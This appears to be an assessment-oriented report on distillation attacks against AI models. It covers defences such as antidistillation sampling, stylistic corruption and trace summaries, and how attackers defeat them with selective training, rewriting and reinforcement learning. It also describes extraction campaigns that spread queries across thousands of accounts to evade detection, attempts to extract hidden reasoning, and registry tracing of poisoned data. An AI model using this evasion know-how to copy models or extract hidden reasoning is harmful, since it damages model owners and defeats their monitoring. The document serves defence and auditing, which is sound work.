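Allouah and colleagues tested their defence against the attacker that had defeated antidistillation sampling. This attacker is a student model that gives more weight to the most useful answers. On GSM8K, it scored 49%, compared with 39% for a student that weighted all answers equally. On MATH, a harder set of problems, selective weighting raised the student's score from about 9% to 13% under both defences.

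A stronger objection is that, on GSM8K, these defenses harm the owner's customers almost as much as they harm the copier. Against the selective student, antidistillation sampling lowered both the teacher's and the student's accuracy by about five points. Product-of-Experts lowered the teacher's by about six points and the student's by about seven.

Discarding obviously broken answers does not explain the selective student's success. Training an ordinary student only on traces without unexpected scripts or long repetitions raised its score by 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. The selective student, which used no such filter, still scored more than 12 points higher in both cases. An attacker who also sent extra queries or rewrote the answers could recover more, so the 49% is a lower limit on what leaks.

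### Defences after reinforcement learning

In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a copier would benefit from adding reinforcement learning after distillation. A Llama-3.2-3B model initially averaged 2% on three sets of mathematics problems. Distillation alone raised this to 20%, reinforcement learning alone to 24%, and the two together to 31%. A rival with enough computing power would presumably use both.

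Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution if the student sometimes produces one. Distillation makes the student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. The copied answers therefore don't have to make the student reliable, which may be why moderate damage to them matters so little after this further training. Two antidistillation sampling settings lost almost all their effect this way. The weaker one had already cut the teacher's score by 10%, which the researchers thought too much for a commercial service.

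The team then tested the defence that large providers use, which is to replace reasoning traces with summaries. They had a weak model expand the summaries and answers into approximate traces, then trained a student model on those. With an open teacher, whose full traces were available for comparison, this student initially did worse than one trained on the full traces. After both students had reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap on the two harder sets of problems. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The evidence for Gemini Flash 3.6 is weaker because it had no full-trace comparison.

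Javaheri and colleagues argue that defences applied to single answers probably can't stop distillation, because a researcher and a copier who ask for the same proof need the same steps. Their student models had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematical. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs a way to check answers, which exists for mathematics and much programming but not for tasks like writing a letter to a policyholder. The result is most worrying, then, for owners whose models solve problems with checkable answers.

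### The case for stylistic corruption

The November paper, *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tries to avoid this conflict by altering answers only for users the provider has flagged as copiers. The defence changes the style of the teacher's explanations. One style begins with an irrelevant problem, another follows a wrong approach before correcting it, a third uses dense jargon and a fourth imitates rough notes.

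To prepare a style, the owner collects plain and styled answers to the same questions and records the teacher's internal numbers while it processes each. The average difference between the two gives a direction, $v$, scaled to length 1. While the teacher writes for a flagged user, the software adds a little of that direction to the internal numbers $x$:

$$x_{\text{defended}} = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert v$$

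The experiments used a strength $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.1. In the example shown, a user's instruction to write plainly did not cancel the change, because the software makes the change inside the model.

With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, a mixture of the four styles lowered the accuracy of four students by roughly 6% to 12% on mathematics, with little effect on the teacher's accuracy. The students' accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice questions. The irrelevant-problem style alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32% on GSM8K, although the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. The defence seems to add little computation. On 20 sample problems, it made generation 18% slower, while antidistillation sampling took more than three times as long as normal.

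The table compares the attackers that this defence faced with those that weakened earlier ones.

| What the attacker does | Stylistic corruption | Earlier defences |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as received | Accuracy 6% to 12% lower | Large effect from antidistillation sampling; none clear from ordinary paraphrasing |
| Paraphrases them with a simple tool | Protection remained | Trace rewriting also held |
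| Cleans or rewrites them more thoroughly | A capable model removed most of the protection | A short program undid much of antidistillation sampling |
| Gives more weight to useful answers | No test | Weakened antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts |
| Adds reinforcement learning | No test | Moderate antidistillation sampling and trace summaries lost almost all their effect |
| Keeps half its queries from being flagged | No clear protection | Most altered every user's answers |

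Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which rewrote the answers, is slightly larger than the teacher. Some of the students' recovery may have come from its own mathematical ability, and an attacker copying a leading model would have no rewriter as good as the teacher. But removing a digression takes much less skill than solving the problem, so a weaker rewriter might do almost as well.

The lack of a reinforcement-learning test matters more. Stylistic corruption had only a modest effect, and larger effects from antidistillation sampling disappeared after reinforcement learning. Stylistic corruption works differently, so its effect might last longer, but the results give no evidence that it would.

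The defence also depends on a detector that the paper assumes and does not test. The defence had a pronounced effect only when at least 75% of the answers the copier received were altered. At 50% or below, student models did about as well as with no defence. A copier who spreads queries over many accounts therefore only needs about half of the queries to escape detection.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

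Defenders reply that a defence can be useful without making copying impossible. *Antidistillation is Cheap* presents its method as a low-cost deterrent that makes attackers spend more on collecting and cleaning answers. Flagged users also keep receiving plausible text, so they may pay for a large collection before finding out that it trains a poor student model. Javaheri and colleagues accept a version of this argument for summaries, which force the attacker to do extra processing and can keep passwords and other secrets in the hidden reasoning from leaking.

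The argument is reasonable, since locks and passwords also work by making intrusion more expensive. Supporting it requires measuring the attacker's cost in money, and a drop in the student model's accuracy doesn't measure that. The owner should choose a recovered share, such as 60%, and find the lowest total cost at which any tested attacker reaches it with and without the defence. The total must include calls, rewriting, computing, and staff time.

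Suppose that copying a model to that level costs $10,000 in calls and $90,000 in training. A defence that doubles the number of calls needed raises the total by 10%, to $110,000. A rival that would need $1 million to build a similar model independently will still copy. The defence starts to deter that rival only when it raises the cost of copying close to $1 million, or delays the copy until it is no longer worth having.

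The available figures don't point to increases on that scale. Allouah and colleagues tested a selective student that recovered, without extra calls, most of the accuracy that an ordinary student lost to antidistillation sampling on GSM8K. Javaheri and colleagues describe expanding summaries as taking few resources compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. An attacker who discovers stylistic corruption late can still use at least some of the answers already bought, because a capable model can rewrite them.

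### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the student's score before training, after training on undefended answers, and after training on defended ones, along with the teacher's score with and without the defense. If the assumed attacker would use reinforcement learning, the owner should also report the score of a student trained only that way, because none of that student's improvement comes from copied answers.

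The owner should then report the best copy that any attacker obtained. The attackers should know about the defence and be able to repeat questions, rewrite the answers with a capable model and favour the useful ones. Where answers can be checked, they should finish training the copy with reinforcement learning. If the owner tests only some of these methods, it should limit its claim to the attackers it tested.

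Evidence about how altered answers affect customers has to cover more than accuracy. The assessor should read a random sample of altered answers beside the originals and compare their length, speed and how easily a person can follow them. Counting words was enough to reveal how trace rewriting had changed answers to GSM8K problems. The sample should cover each major use of the model, because a change that does not harm mathematical answers can still break code.

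If the defence acts only on suspected copiers, the assessor needs to know how many of a copier's queries the detector misses when the copier spreads them across many accounts, and how many honest customers it wrongly flags. The assessor must also test the defence with the exact settings used in service. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the stand-in student in antidistillation sampling with a smaller one without changing the strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%.

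An owner who can't supply these results may still use the defence, but should base the resistance claim on the recovered share measured with the defence switched off.

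## What monitoring of live services shows about extraction

In a laboratory test, the tester decides how many queries the attacker may send. A provider that monitors its own service can count the queries real attackers send, and in 2026 several AI companies published such counts. The largest are thousands of times higher than a typical laboratory limit. However, these companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and their counts include only the traffic they noticed.

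### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with that of unrelated customers.

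Google had published its own case ten days earlier. TechInformed describes it as an attempt, using more than 100,000 prompts, to make the Gemini model reveal its reasoning traces.

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three Chinese companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher counts than the February post. The last column of the table divides Anthropic's figures to show how busy each account was.

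| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gives a number | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million a day | About 860 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 for almost 300,000 exchanges in ten days | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
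| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 for about 770,000 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Some of that growth may come from better detection, since Anthropic can only count the exchanges it has learned to recognise.

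Alibaba's total is about 15,000 times the 10,000 prompts that Jiang's comparison of defences used. A test of that size therefore gives little evidence of what a company with Alibaba's access could train. The insurer doesn't have to test claims-sorter with 151 million calls, because nobody would make that many to copy a letter sorter, but the developer of a leading general-purpose model can't dismiss that number as unrealistic.

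Exchange counts differ from the query and data budgets of a test. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were distinct, and some of the traffic served other purposes. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. For both companies, the count overstates how many answers were used directly to train a student model.

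In another case, monitoring understates extraction. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. Ordinary users wrote those prompts, so the provider's logs would show no attacker.

The list price of a query is also a poor guide to how many queries a campaign can afford. Anthropic describes accounts opened with stolen cards and requests sent with API keys stolen from other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. An assessor who divides a rival's likely spending by the price per call could set the query budget much too low.

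### Why a limit on each account may never trigger

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. The insurer allows each account 2,000 calls a day, so an account could make all 670 in one day without reaching the limit. Spread over a month, they would come to about 22 a day, which is light use for a programmer.

Some accounts were used more heavily than the average suggests. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each, and a strict limit might have caught the busiest of them. But a copier can respond to a lower limit by opening more accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts a day per account, 24,000 accounts could still send 2.4 million prompts a day and reach 16 million within a week.

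A campaign against OpenAI was spread even more thinly across users. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' reasoning traces, which it withholds from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI dated the first low-level activity to 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it shut the operation down.

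That is four prompts per user over two days, too few for any usable limit to stop. The 16,000 were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news article. Researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models in 2026, and the providers then blocked the method.

### Signals that link accounts

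Because each account can look normal, detection depends on what accounts have in common. In DeepSeek's February traffic, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Forty accounts paid for with one card probably have one owner. If they also start and stop together, or take turns so that none sends too many requests, a program is probably distributing work among them.

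Prompts can also give clues that someone is copying a model. Copiers need many answers that show the abilities they want, so they tend to send large numbers of similarly structured prompts on a few subjects. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

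A change in the service can also reveal that accounts are working together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch at the same time.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies do three things. The first is to detect anomalous prompts, accounts and networks, especially subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. The second is to subtly alter responses to suspected copiers, which helps only if the company recognises most of a copier's queries. The third is to share intelligence, so that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers can connect activity that each sees only in part.

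Sharing information between services matters because a copier can split its work among them. A company that needs nine million answers might send three million prompts to each of three services, using different accounts on each. If one service finds the payment details used for the copier's accounts, it can pass them on so the others can search for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share such information with other developers.

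Copiers have found ways to make their prompts less useful for detecting extraction. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off Claude's replies as its own model's. These requests come from real users, so they are as varied as honest traffic, and they give the copier new prompts without the work of writing them. Because the text of such requests contains little evidence of extraction, a provider has to rely on payment, network and account data.

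### Why false alarms matter

Suppose copiers control 1,000 of a provider's million accounts, and the provider's detector flags 90% of the copiers' accounts and only 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 copier accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of honest accounts flagged to 999, still slightly more than half of the total flagged.

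Combining signals greatly reduces the number of honest accounts banned. Suppose half of the 900 flagged copier accounts share a payment card with another flagged account, and only 1% of the 9,990 flagged honest ones do. If the provider bans only the flagged accounts that share a card, it bans 450 copier accounts and about 100 honest ones, and leaves the copiers' other 550 accounts running. Real signals are less independent than this, because colleagues at one company may well share a card and send similar prompts.

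Honest customers do many of the things copiers do. A teacher may ask for worked solutions, and a software company may have a model grade thousands of outputs from its own product. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, warns that every common method of extracting reasoning also has benign uses. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the same problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

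*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports from Anthropic's October post that the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning makes false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. If the rate were 0.1% per request and the errors occurred at random, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned accounts at the first alarm would lose most of its heavy users. Anthropic instead tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests, so honest customers pay for requests blocked by mistake.

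### What the 90% to 99% reduction measures

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The description attached to the post calls this a reduction in "the rate of distillation". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a narrower wording, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". If the narrower wording is right, a distiller who lost the reasoning traces but still collected every final answer would count as almost completely stopped.

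The figure can only include collection that Anthropic detected. As an invented example, suppose copiers used to harvest 120 million traces, of which Anthropic detected 100 million. After the new safeguards it detects 5 million, but some copiers have moved to accounts it doesn't recognise and harvest 40 million there. Anthropic would correctly report a 95% fall in detected collection, but total collection would have fallen by 62.5%, from 120 million to 45 million. The new classifier may well stop hidden copiers too, but an outsider can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

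According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform. The February post said that copiers also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so an assessor should ask whether the figure includes extraction there.

Even a perfectly measured fall in collection doesn't show that the student model is less capable. Cutting a campaign the size of Alibaba's by 90% would leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic's September report also says that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

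Experiments by both companies suggest roughly how much performance a copier loses without full reasoning traces. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while a student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Blocking every full trace would therefore have lowered this student's score by 8.6 points, and it would still have fixed most of the test's faults. To convert the scores into recovered shares, an assessor would also need the teacher's score and the student's score before training.

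日本時事新聞 describes a similar comparison that OpenAI ran with cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on full traces from an OpenAI model and another copy on the summaries that users see, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores when they were allowed to reason the longest.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
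| ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With a much smaller allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the student trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%. Javaheri and colleagues had found essentially no lasting advantage from full traces on hard mathematics, but their students were much smaller and their attacker first expanded the summaries. Hiding the traces therefore probably helps the owner in some tasks, but how much depends on the student, the task and what the copier does with the summaries.

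A copier can also switch to another model. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu stopped trying to extract Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities after safeguards degraded its attacks, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* (2026) describes reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the reports are true, extraction from Claude could fall by 99% while the copiers' models kept improving.

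Anthropic also reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the first attack, and that its safeguards have cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Copiers who use their own payment cards bring in revenue, so a provider has a financial reason not to look for them too hard. The reported loss therefore makes it more credible that Anthropic acted, but it doesn't make the 90% to 99% figure more precise.

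### A success rate per attempt

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a test in which six AI models attacked the company's own models and changed their approach according to the responses. The attackers saw only what an outside user would see. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

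This is a better-defined measurement than a fall in harvested data, because OpenAI knew about every attempt. But the model and the safeguards both changed between the two tests, so the figures don't measure the effect of the safeguards alone. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because a filter that refused nearly everything would score well too.

An attacker needs only one method that works. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests to Claude, each with a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. If 0.2% of 12,000 requests succeeded, the attacker would have about 24 working methods. The provider's speed in noticing and blocking those methods would then matter more than the average success rate.

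### How much distillation explains

China has denied the American accusations. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts how much of the Chinese companies' progress distillation explains. In their advisory, however, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the answers, but not how much the answers contributed to their models. Measuring that would require training two versions of the same model, one with the answers and one without, and only the accused companies could make that comparison. The White House memorandum of April was more cautious than the advisory. It acknowledged that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted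 in Daily AI Bites, 2026).

Some details in the advisory also deserve checking. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek first released R1. Those two models could only have contributed to later versions of R1 or V3.

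The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In Anthropic's September report, the Moonshot case mainly concerns Claude Opus, and only the Zhipu case describes attempts on Fable. The agencies may have evidence from other sources. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July, before the advisory, researchers had objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claims about K3, and that some had pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

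Outsiders can't check most of the attributions either. Anthropic describes its methods, such as matching request data to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that the company cited no technical evidence and declined to share more for security reasons.

Lambert's side had a good argument in February, when DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges counted. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic counted about 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges over two weeks in July. Large-scale collection seems well established, since several American companies found it separately. How much it improved the resulting models is still mostly unmeasured.

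### Monitoring records an auditor can use

For a small service, the most useful record is the total number of calls, which requires no detector. If the insurer's logs show that outside users made 30,000 calls to claims-sorter between 1 March and the change in April, no copier can have made more than that in the period, even with many accounts that all looked like ordinary customers. The March test allowed 50,000 calls through the same interface, so it covers anything a copier could have done by then, as long as the logs are complete. For a provider that answers billions of requests, the total is too large to set a useful limit.

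The auditor should also ask for the alerts, each with the time, the accounts, the model version, the version of the detection rule, the reason for the alert and what staff did about it. A count of banned accounts is weak evidence without these details. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but a high number could mean good detection, many attackers or many mistakes.

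An absence of alerts is even harder to interpret, because a provider doesn't know about the campaigns it missed. The extraction test can show how much the monitoring misses. If the tester spreads the 50,000 calls over 25 accounts without warning the monitoring team, the auditor can later compare the list of test accounts with the alerts. If the team flagged only five of the accounts, it missed 80%. The insurer currently has no check for one person holding several accounts, so it might well miss all 25.

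To estimate how often it raises false alarms, the provider can have staff review a random sample of flagged accounts and record how many belonged to honest customers. It should also keep records of upheld complaints from banned customers, although many honest customers will leave without complaining.

OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences. An auditor can pick several attacks from that record and ask for the result of each retry. If the provider receives warnings from other companies, the auditor can check whether it acts on them by comparing the dates it received them with the dates it searched its own logs.

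The auditor can do most of these checks using call counts, times, account numbers and model versions, without the text of customers' prompts. The insurer's logs therefore need not become another store of private claims letters. If the wording matters, as it does when reviewing a suspected template, the auditor can read a small sample on the insurer's premises.

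## What a registry entry must contain

Call logs and test reports usually identify a model by a version number or a hash. An auditor has to use the registry to find out what went into that model, who approved it and where it ran. An entry that supports a security claim covers the model's identity, parent model, datasets, code and environment, training run, evaluations, approvals, deployments and retirement.

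### The fields and the questions they answer

The content hash, unlike the name and version number, shows whether the deployed file is the one the tester attacked. The entry should also name the hash algorithm, which is needed to recompute the hash. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which lists what an inventory of software components should include, added the hash and the algorithm in July.

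Names are especially unreliable when a model exists in several compressed forms. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* cites a public repository with four versions of Qwen3-8B, each with its weights rounded to a different precision, and explains how to give each file its own identifier.

The parent-model field helps an incident team work out what a model inherited. A backdoor in the parent's weights may survive fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The field must record the parent's publisher, release, licence and hash, and where and when the parent was downloaded.

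The main questions about a dataset are whether somebody could have tampered with it and whether the company had the right to use it. The entry should include each dataset's source, collection date, licence, hash, and filtering and labelling steps. Every processing step produces a new file, which needs its own hash. If the insurer hashed only the raw export, someone could change labels during cleaning and the registry would have no record of it. Evaluation data needs the same details so the auditor can check whether it overlaps with the training data.

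An attacker who alters a software library on the training machine can compromise a model even if its data is clean, so the entry should identify the exact commit of the training code and the environment it ran in. Many teams train from a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, and they can record the image's hash. The training-run field lists the times, settings and random seed. Someone would need all of this information to repeat the run and check that this code and data produced these weights.

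Evaluation records show what the company knew about the model, and when. For an extraction test, they should include both budgets, the interface profile, the student, the recovered share, the agreement and a hash of the full report. MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers* recommends attaching the raw scores and the IDs of the test run and its dataset before anyone asks to deploy the model.

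An approval should show who accepted the risk and on what evidence. MLflow suggests recording the approver's identity and role, the decision, the reasons, the time and a link to the evidence. An auditor can use the time to tell whether the approver could have read a particular test report.

Deployment records show what outsiders could access. Each needs a start date, an end date, the hash of the deployed weights and the interface profile. The profile belongs in the deployment record rather than the model version record because an engineer can turn on log-probabilities without changing the weights.

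The retirement field records whether anyone can still reach an old model. A copier who meets better defences may turn to an older version, as Anthropic reported Zhipu did. MLflow recommends setting a planned retirement date at registration. At retirement, staff should revoke the old version's access keys, archive its weights and confirm that no live service still uses it.

### A complete entry for claims-sorter

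Here is an invented entry for version 1 of the insurer's model, as it might look in June. The hashes are shortened; a full hash from SHA-256, a common algorithm, has 64 characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | claims-sorter, version 1; SHA-256 hash 7c41…e09b |
| Owner and purpose | Claims department; sorts letters by urgency |
| Parent model | letter-base, release 2.1; hash 1f8a…33d0; downloaded from the publisher on 8 January; open licence; training data unknown |
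| Raw dataset | 60,000 letters from the claims archive, exported on 12 January by the claims analyst; internal use only; hash b65e…9a12 |
| Labelling | Urgency assigned by claims staff when each letter arrived |
| Filtering | Script replaced names and policy numbers; no letters removed; resulting file has hash d07b…41fc |
| Code and environment | Commit 90ad3f1; container image hash c3d7…08e5 |
| Training run | Run 118, 20 January, three hours; seed 7; settings file hash 66f1…b2a4 |
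| Accuracy evaluation | 94% of 1,000 separate letters correct; test file hash 5d2c…7e90 |
| Extraction evaluation | 9 to 20 March; 50,000 calls; data budget not recorded; recovered share 75%; no limit set beforehand; report hash e8f0…1c3d |
| Approval | Head of claims, 26 February, on the accuracy evaluation |
| Deployment | 1 March to 14 April; interface profile hash 2ab9…d615 (label only, 2,000 calls a day per account) |
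| Retirement | Planned for 31 December; replaced on 14 April; access keys revoked on 15 April; weights archived for seven years |

A complete entry can contain gaps, as long as it marks them. CISA asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. Here the tester never recorded the data budget, and a blank cell could have led a reader to assume that the budget equalled the 50,000 calls.

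The dates also show a weakness in the insurer's process. The head of claims approved the model before the extraction test began, so they can't have taken the 75% into account.

### Lineage as a directed graph

The links between records form a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a dataset, a model or a version of the code, and each arrow runs from an ingredient to something made with it. The April retraining started from version 1's weights, so part of the graph for claims-sorter looks like this:

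$$\text{raw letters} \to \text{masked letters} \to \text{version 1} \to \text{version 2}$$

Arrows also run from letter-base and the January code to version 1, and from the April letters to version 2. A point's descendants are all the points an auditor can reach from it by following the arrows forward. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for audit evidence that maintains this kind of traceability between training data, model versions and deployed systems.

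Suppose the insurer learns in June that somebody had changed the urgency labels on 400 of the raw letters before training. It needs to know which deployed models learned from that poisoned dataset. The registry has to find

$$\text{descendants}(\text{raw letters}) \cap \text{models in service}$$

A search of the dataset fields for hash b65e…9a12 finds only version 1, which left service in April, so the insurer might conclude that it has nothing to fix. Following the graph's arrows also leads to version 2, which inherited version 1's weights and now sorts every letter. The bad labels could have affected version 2, and the insurer would have to test whether they did. According to MLflow, a registry that needs more than a few minutes for such a query is no better than a spreadsheet.

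The auditor asks exactly which model the extraction test covered. The March report contains the weight hash 7c41…e09b and the profile hash 2ab9…d615. In the registry, the weight hash matches version 1, and both hashes match the deployment that ran from 1 March to 14 April. A search for tests recorded under version 2's hash returns no results.

This query works only if the deployment record contains the hash of the file that ran. Suppose the operations team compressed version 1 to run on cheaper hardware. The compressed file would have a different hash and might give slightly different answers. If the team copied the original hash into the deployment record, the query would match the original file, even though the compressed one ran. The team should register the compressed file as a separate model, with an arrow from the original.

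#### When a link is only a name

Recording a name instead of a hash in a registry entry can make a question impossible to answer. Suppose the publisher of letter-base announces that an intruder replaced the weights on its website between 5 and 9 January, under the same release number, and publishes the hash of the bad file. The insurer, which downloaded the model on 8 January, can compare that hash with the one in its registry entry, 1f8a…33d0, to find out whether it trained on the bad file, which the name and release number would not show.

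If the entry contained only "letter-base, release 2.1", the insurer would have to look for a saved copy. Even after finding and hashing one, it would still have to show that the training run used that copy. Without that evidence, it would have to treat version 1 and all its descendants as suspect.

Identifying models only by name can also create loops in the lineage graph. If version 2 of claims-sorter descends from version 1, the graph shows claims-sorter as its own parent, and the order of the versions is lost. Identifying each file by its hash prevents loops, because a file has to exist before anyone can use it to make another.

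### Models and data with awkward origins

The publisher of letter-base has not disclosed the model's training data. Under CISA's rule, the insurer should mark that data as unknown, while the publisher, which presumably knows what it is, should mark it as withheld in its own record. The hash identifies the exact parent model but doesn't show what data it was trained on.

A query about poisoned data should then be able to return "affected", "possibly affected" or "not affected". If a public collection of letters turns out to be poisoned, the registry should list claims-sorter as "possibly affected". A system that returns only confirmed matches would omit it, and staff could easily conclude that the model was safe.

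Synthetic data comes from another model, so it adds an arrow from that model to the dataset. Suppose the insurer has too few urgent letters and asks a commercial model to write 5,000 more. The insurer can hash the letters but not the model, because it never has the weight file. It should record the provider, the model name and version the provider gave, the dates, the prompts, and the terms of service, which show whether the provider allowed the insurer to train on the letters. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) voluntary list of minimum elements for AI inventories includes the methods used to create synthetic data and any models used for distillation.

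Merged models have more than one parent and may have no training run of their own. A developer can combine two fine-tuned models with the same architecture by averaging their weights:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\, w_A + (1-\alpha)\, w_B$$

where $\alpha$ is the proportion taken from model A. The merged model descends from every dataset behind both parents, although nobody trained it on any of them directly. Its entry needs both parents' hashes, the value of $\alpha$ and the code that did the averaging. A registry with a single predecessor field would lose half of this lineage. The format described by OWASP CycloneDX has a list of ancestors, so it can hold both.

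Continual retraining creates a different problem for the registry. A company that retrains a model every night creates 365 versions a year. CISA expects a new inventory for every version, but concedes that changes this frequent could overwhelm the producers and operators of cloud software. It suggests that an API could supply snapshots of the current components. No team will fill in a form every night, so this works only if software writes the entries.

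If each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, one poisoned batch affects every later version, even after the company deletes the batch. The company can at least use the registry to find the last version from before the batch arrived and restart from there. An extraction test is also harder to apply to such a model, because the hash recorded with the test matches only one night's weights.

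### Formats for sharing the record

A company can store these fields however it likes, but customers and auditors need a format their own software can read. CISA names two widely used formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

CycloneDX has supported a machine-learning bill of materials since version 1.5. It records a model as a component that has an identifier, which can include a commit hash, and a "pedigree", which lists the model's ancestors. A dataset can be a separate component or a description inside the model's record. OWASP CycloneDX suggests the in-record description for private data, which would include the insurer's letters. A separate component is better for finding which models used a poisoned dataset, because several models can refer to the same dataset by one identifier.

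The official examples omit identifying details that the format allows. One in the guide shows a model derived from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but identifies the parent without a version or hash. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a parent's name and version, and identifies the training dataset by a web address and the word "SNAPSHOT", but includes no hashes. An engineer who copied these examples would produce a valid record that could not be used to answer the letter-base query. The format describes an ancestor in the same way as any other component, so the engineer could easily add a commit hash to its identifier.

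Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models, datasets, software builds, licences and provenance. It divides its requirements into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets, and ISO/IEC has a draft international standard based on them. The AI profile requires every AI package to link to a licence. Training information is optional, according to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a summary of the profile's properties. A record could therefore conform to the profile without describing how the developer trained the model.

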